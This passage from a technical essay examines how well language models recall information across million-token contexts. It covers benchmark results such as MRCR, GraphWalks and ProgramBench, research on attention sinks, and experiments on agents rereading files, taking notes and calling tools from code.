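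Laboratories now often report results on MRCR, a test that OpenAI published. In its hardest version, a long conversation contains eight answers to the same request, such as eight poems on one subject, and the model must reproduce the one with a given number. This requires choosing among similar passages by their order and copying the chosen one exactly, both of which are difficult for attention in the copying tests.

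The scores have changed quickly and have sometimes fallen. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 per cent at a million tokens and Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent. The technology website All Things How lists slightly higher figures for Opus 4.6 and also gives figures for its successor, Opus 4.7. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for the model it announces, released in September 2026, and for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

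| Model | Shorter contexts | Longer contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 (256K) | 78.3 (1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 (256K) | 32.2 (1M) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 (256K–512K) | 73.8 (512K–1M) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 (256K–512K) | 96.3 (512K–1M) |

In *GPT-6 Astra*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) commented that OpenAI may have overcome one of the persistent problems of long contexts. The figures support him for this kind of recall. They also show that attention can distinguish one passage from seven near-copies in several hundred thousand tokens, so training and design can largely overcome the difficulty that the softmax formula creates. OpenAI reports the best score across all levels of reasoning effort, so Astra may have found the eight passages one after another in its written reasoning and counted them, rather than finding the right one in a single lookup.

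Opus 4.7 had the same million-token window as Opus 4.6 and did better on software engineering tests, but its recall at a million tokens was less than half as high. A change in training, network design or how the model reasons before answering could have caused this. Whatever the cause, neither context length nor general ability determines how well a model recalls what it has stored.

GraphWalks, another test, separates simple lookups from chains of them. It fills the context with a long list of connections between items. One version asks for every item that links directly to a given one, and another requires the model to follow connections outwards in several steps. Agentpedia, a website that summarises figures from Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, scored 97.5 on the first version and 79.4 on the second with contexts of a million tokens. It scored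 91.1 on the second version at 256,000 tokens. At a million tokens, then, the model still found nearly all the direct links but made more errors when each lookup depended on the one before.

For newer models, some laboratories have moved away from recall tests. The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports only ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a finished program and its documentation and must write new code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6 per cent of the hidden checks, compared with 85.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 86.3 for Fable 5. Some of its runs filled the whole window of a million tokens. The test resembles real work more closely than finding a poem does, but it can't show how recall changes with length. An agent with poor recall can run the original program again or reopen its own files, and the score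 doesn't measure how often it needs to.

Benchmark scores also don't show what attention heads are doing at these lengths. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) points out that the makers of Kimi K3, a model with a million-token window, published benchmark scores but no measurements of attention. An earlier study of a 15-billion-parameter model found that heads put 46.7 per cent of their attention on the first token, and that adding a gate that lets a head return almost nothing cut this to 4.8 per cent, but its measurements stopped at 128,000 tokens. Kimi K3 uses such gates, and 69 of its 93 layers keep a fixed-size state instead of an entry per token.

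Rizwan and colleagues don't fill the gap themselves. They trained models of about one million parameters and tested them on at most 768 tokens. At the length they had trained on, the models with ordinary attention were right about 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the candidate values in the context. The models built like Kimi K3 didn't learn the task. A model trained to predict every token put 31.6 per cent of its attention on the first token, and a model trained only on the final answer put 4.9 per cent there, yet their recall was almost the same. Where spare attention goes may therefore have little to do with how much a model can retrieve, but recall was too weak to support a firm conclusion.

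They also calculated that measuring recall at eleven places in a million-token context, with a margin of error of seven points at each, would require a model to process 2.16 billion tokens, which is why careful measurements are rare.

### What happens when an agent opens a file again

An agent can retrieve a passage again from its source file, an option that a model answering from a single prompt lacks. If an agent read a lease two hundred thousand tokens ago and now needs the boiler clause, it can have the software search the file for *boiler* and return the surrounding lines. The software reads the characters from disk, converts them to tokens and adds them at the end of the context. The network then encodes them as it would any new text.

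The new entries can draw on the question, as they can when a model copies out a clause while reasoning. They can also draw on the agent's plan and everything it has learned since. They are close to the point of use, where rotary encoding makes them easy to pick out.

Reopening only the clause, unlike repeating the whole prompt, adds hardly any competing entries. In the earlier example, an entry with a score of 6 got 0.4 per cent of the attention against 100,000 entries with a score of 0. An identical second copy would double the clause's share. If the new copy's key scores 8 because it reflects the question, that copy alone gets about 2.9 per cent.

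Unlike an attention head, a search program can also return line 41 or every line that contains *clause 14*, and it reports no match if a word doesn't occur. The model can use it to locate text exactly by position and to establish that something is missing. But the agent first has to recognise that it needs to look, which the agent with the vibration reading apparently did not. It also has to write the right search term, and it still reads the result through attention.

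### Whether tools help

In the editing experiment, Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools for reading and writing files and running code, so that the models fetched the documents instead of receiving them in the prompt. After 20 interactions, all four had preserved less content than without the tools. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3 per cent and GPT-4.1 from 49.5 to 40.4, and the average drop was about 6 points.

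The models with tools opened only 7 to 22 per cent of the unneeded files. This should have raised their scores, since removing those files had helped the models without tools, but other effects of using tools evidently outweighed the benefit. The models made about 8 to 12 tool calls per edit and processed two to five times as many input tokens as they did without tools. They also usually wrote out whole files instead of changing them with code, so they still had to reproduce most of the text. GPT-5.4 used code most often, in 45 per cent of cases, and its scores fell less with tools than those of GPT-5.1 or GPT-4.1. The gap between its scores with and without tools appeared in the first round trip and did not widen afterwards.

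Laban and colleagues describe their software as basic, and their tests had the model fetch a document more than return to it. The experiment shows that tools alone don't make a model preserve text, but not whether rereading a passage just before using it would help.

In the agent experiment, tools and changes to the context mostly helped. Zeng and colleagues tried several methods at 128,000 tokens:

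| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra method | 38.7 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| Deleting old tool results | 40.0 | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| Files for the agent's own notes | 44.0 | 30.7 | 8.0 |
| Calling tools from code | 49.3 | 30.7 | 24.0 |

Each score comes from 75 runs, so one run is worth 1.3 points and the gains from deleting old results are close to zero. The software deletes the results from the conversation text and the network encodes the rest again, so this should leave no traces of them, unlike deletion from a cache. An agent can also fetch the deleted results again if it needs them.

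Calling tools from code gave the highest scores of the methods in the table for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, tied with notes for Gemini, and also raised the score of Claude Opus 4.5. The agent writes a short program that calls the tools, processes their output and returns only the result. A reading of 1.61 can go from the database to the spreadsheet without the network having to reproduce it. The program can also go through every page of a catalogue, which the agent that stopped at 100 products failed to do. The gain therefore supports keeping data out of the stored state, which is a different remedy from encoding it again.

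Using notes is closer to rereading, because the agent writes down what it has found and the network encodes the text again when the agent opens the file later. Notes helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini but not DeepSeek, which suggests that a model has to learn how to use them. Similarly, Anthropic reports that access to persistent files improved Claude Fable 5's play in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's.

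In Codex, OpenAI's software for programming agents, the model used to replace the history with a summary when the context window filled up, and each summary could leave out details such as why an earlier fix had failed. With Astra, the agent can keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier windows for a requirement or a test result. The details remain available as text even if a summary leaves them out. OpenAI gives no figure for how much this improves results.

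The way software manages context can greatly affect the same model's performance. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models explore unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's. Willison notes that OpenAI's version keeps the model's reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations. Because both features were on at once, it is unclear from the scores how much each contributed.

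### What records of real work can't separate

The log of an agent's run contains the model's input and output text. It shows whether a passage ever reached the model, which is enough to explain cases such as the unread products and the text cut off at the window's limit. When the right value was in the context but the model output a wrong one, the log can't show whether the network encoded the value poorly, an attention head retrieved a different value, or the output stage gave a more familiar continuation a higher probability. Training affects all three, so it isn't a separate explanation.

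Repeating the run narrows the possibilities only a little. If the agent writes 2.46 every time, the error is systematic, but a systematic error can arise at any of these stages. A natural next test would be to show the model the row again just before it writes the value. If it then wrote 1.61, the improvement could come from the fresh encoding, the second copy's position close to the point of use, or simply having two copies of the right number, so the test would not identify the original fault.

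To separate these explanations, researchers would have to intervene in the network, as Ok and Lee did with answer options. They could replace the old entries for the row with the fresh ones while leaving the text, its length and position unchanged. If the error disappeared, the old encoding caused it. If it remained, they could check whether the heads attended to the right row, and whether the right digits scored almost as high as the wrong ones. Outsiders can't do this with Claude, Gemini or the main GPT models, but they can with models whose weights are public. The agent experiment included DeepSeek V3.2 and the editing experiment included Kimi K2.5, so researchers could start from failures those models have already produced.
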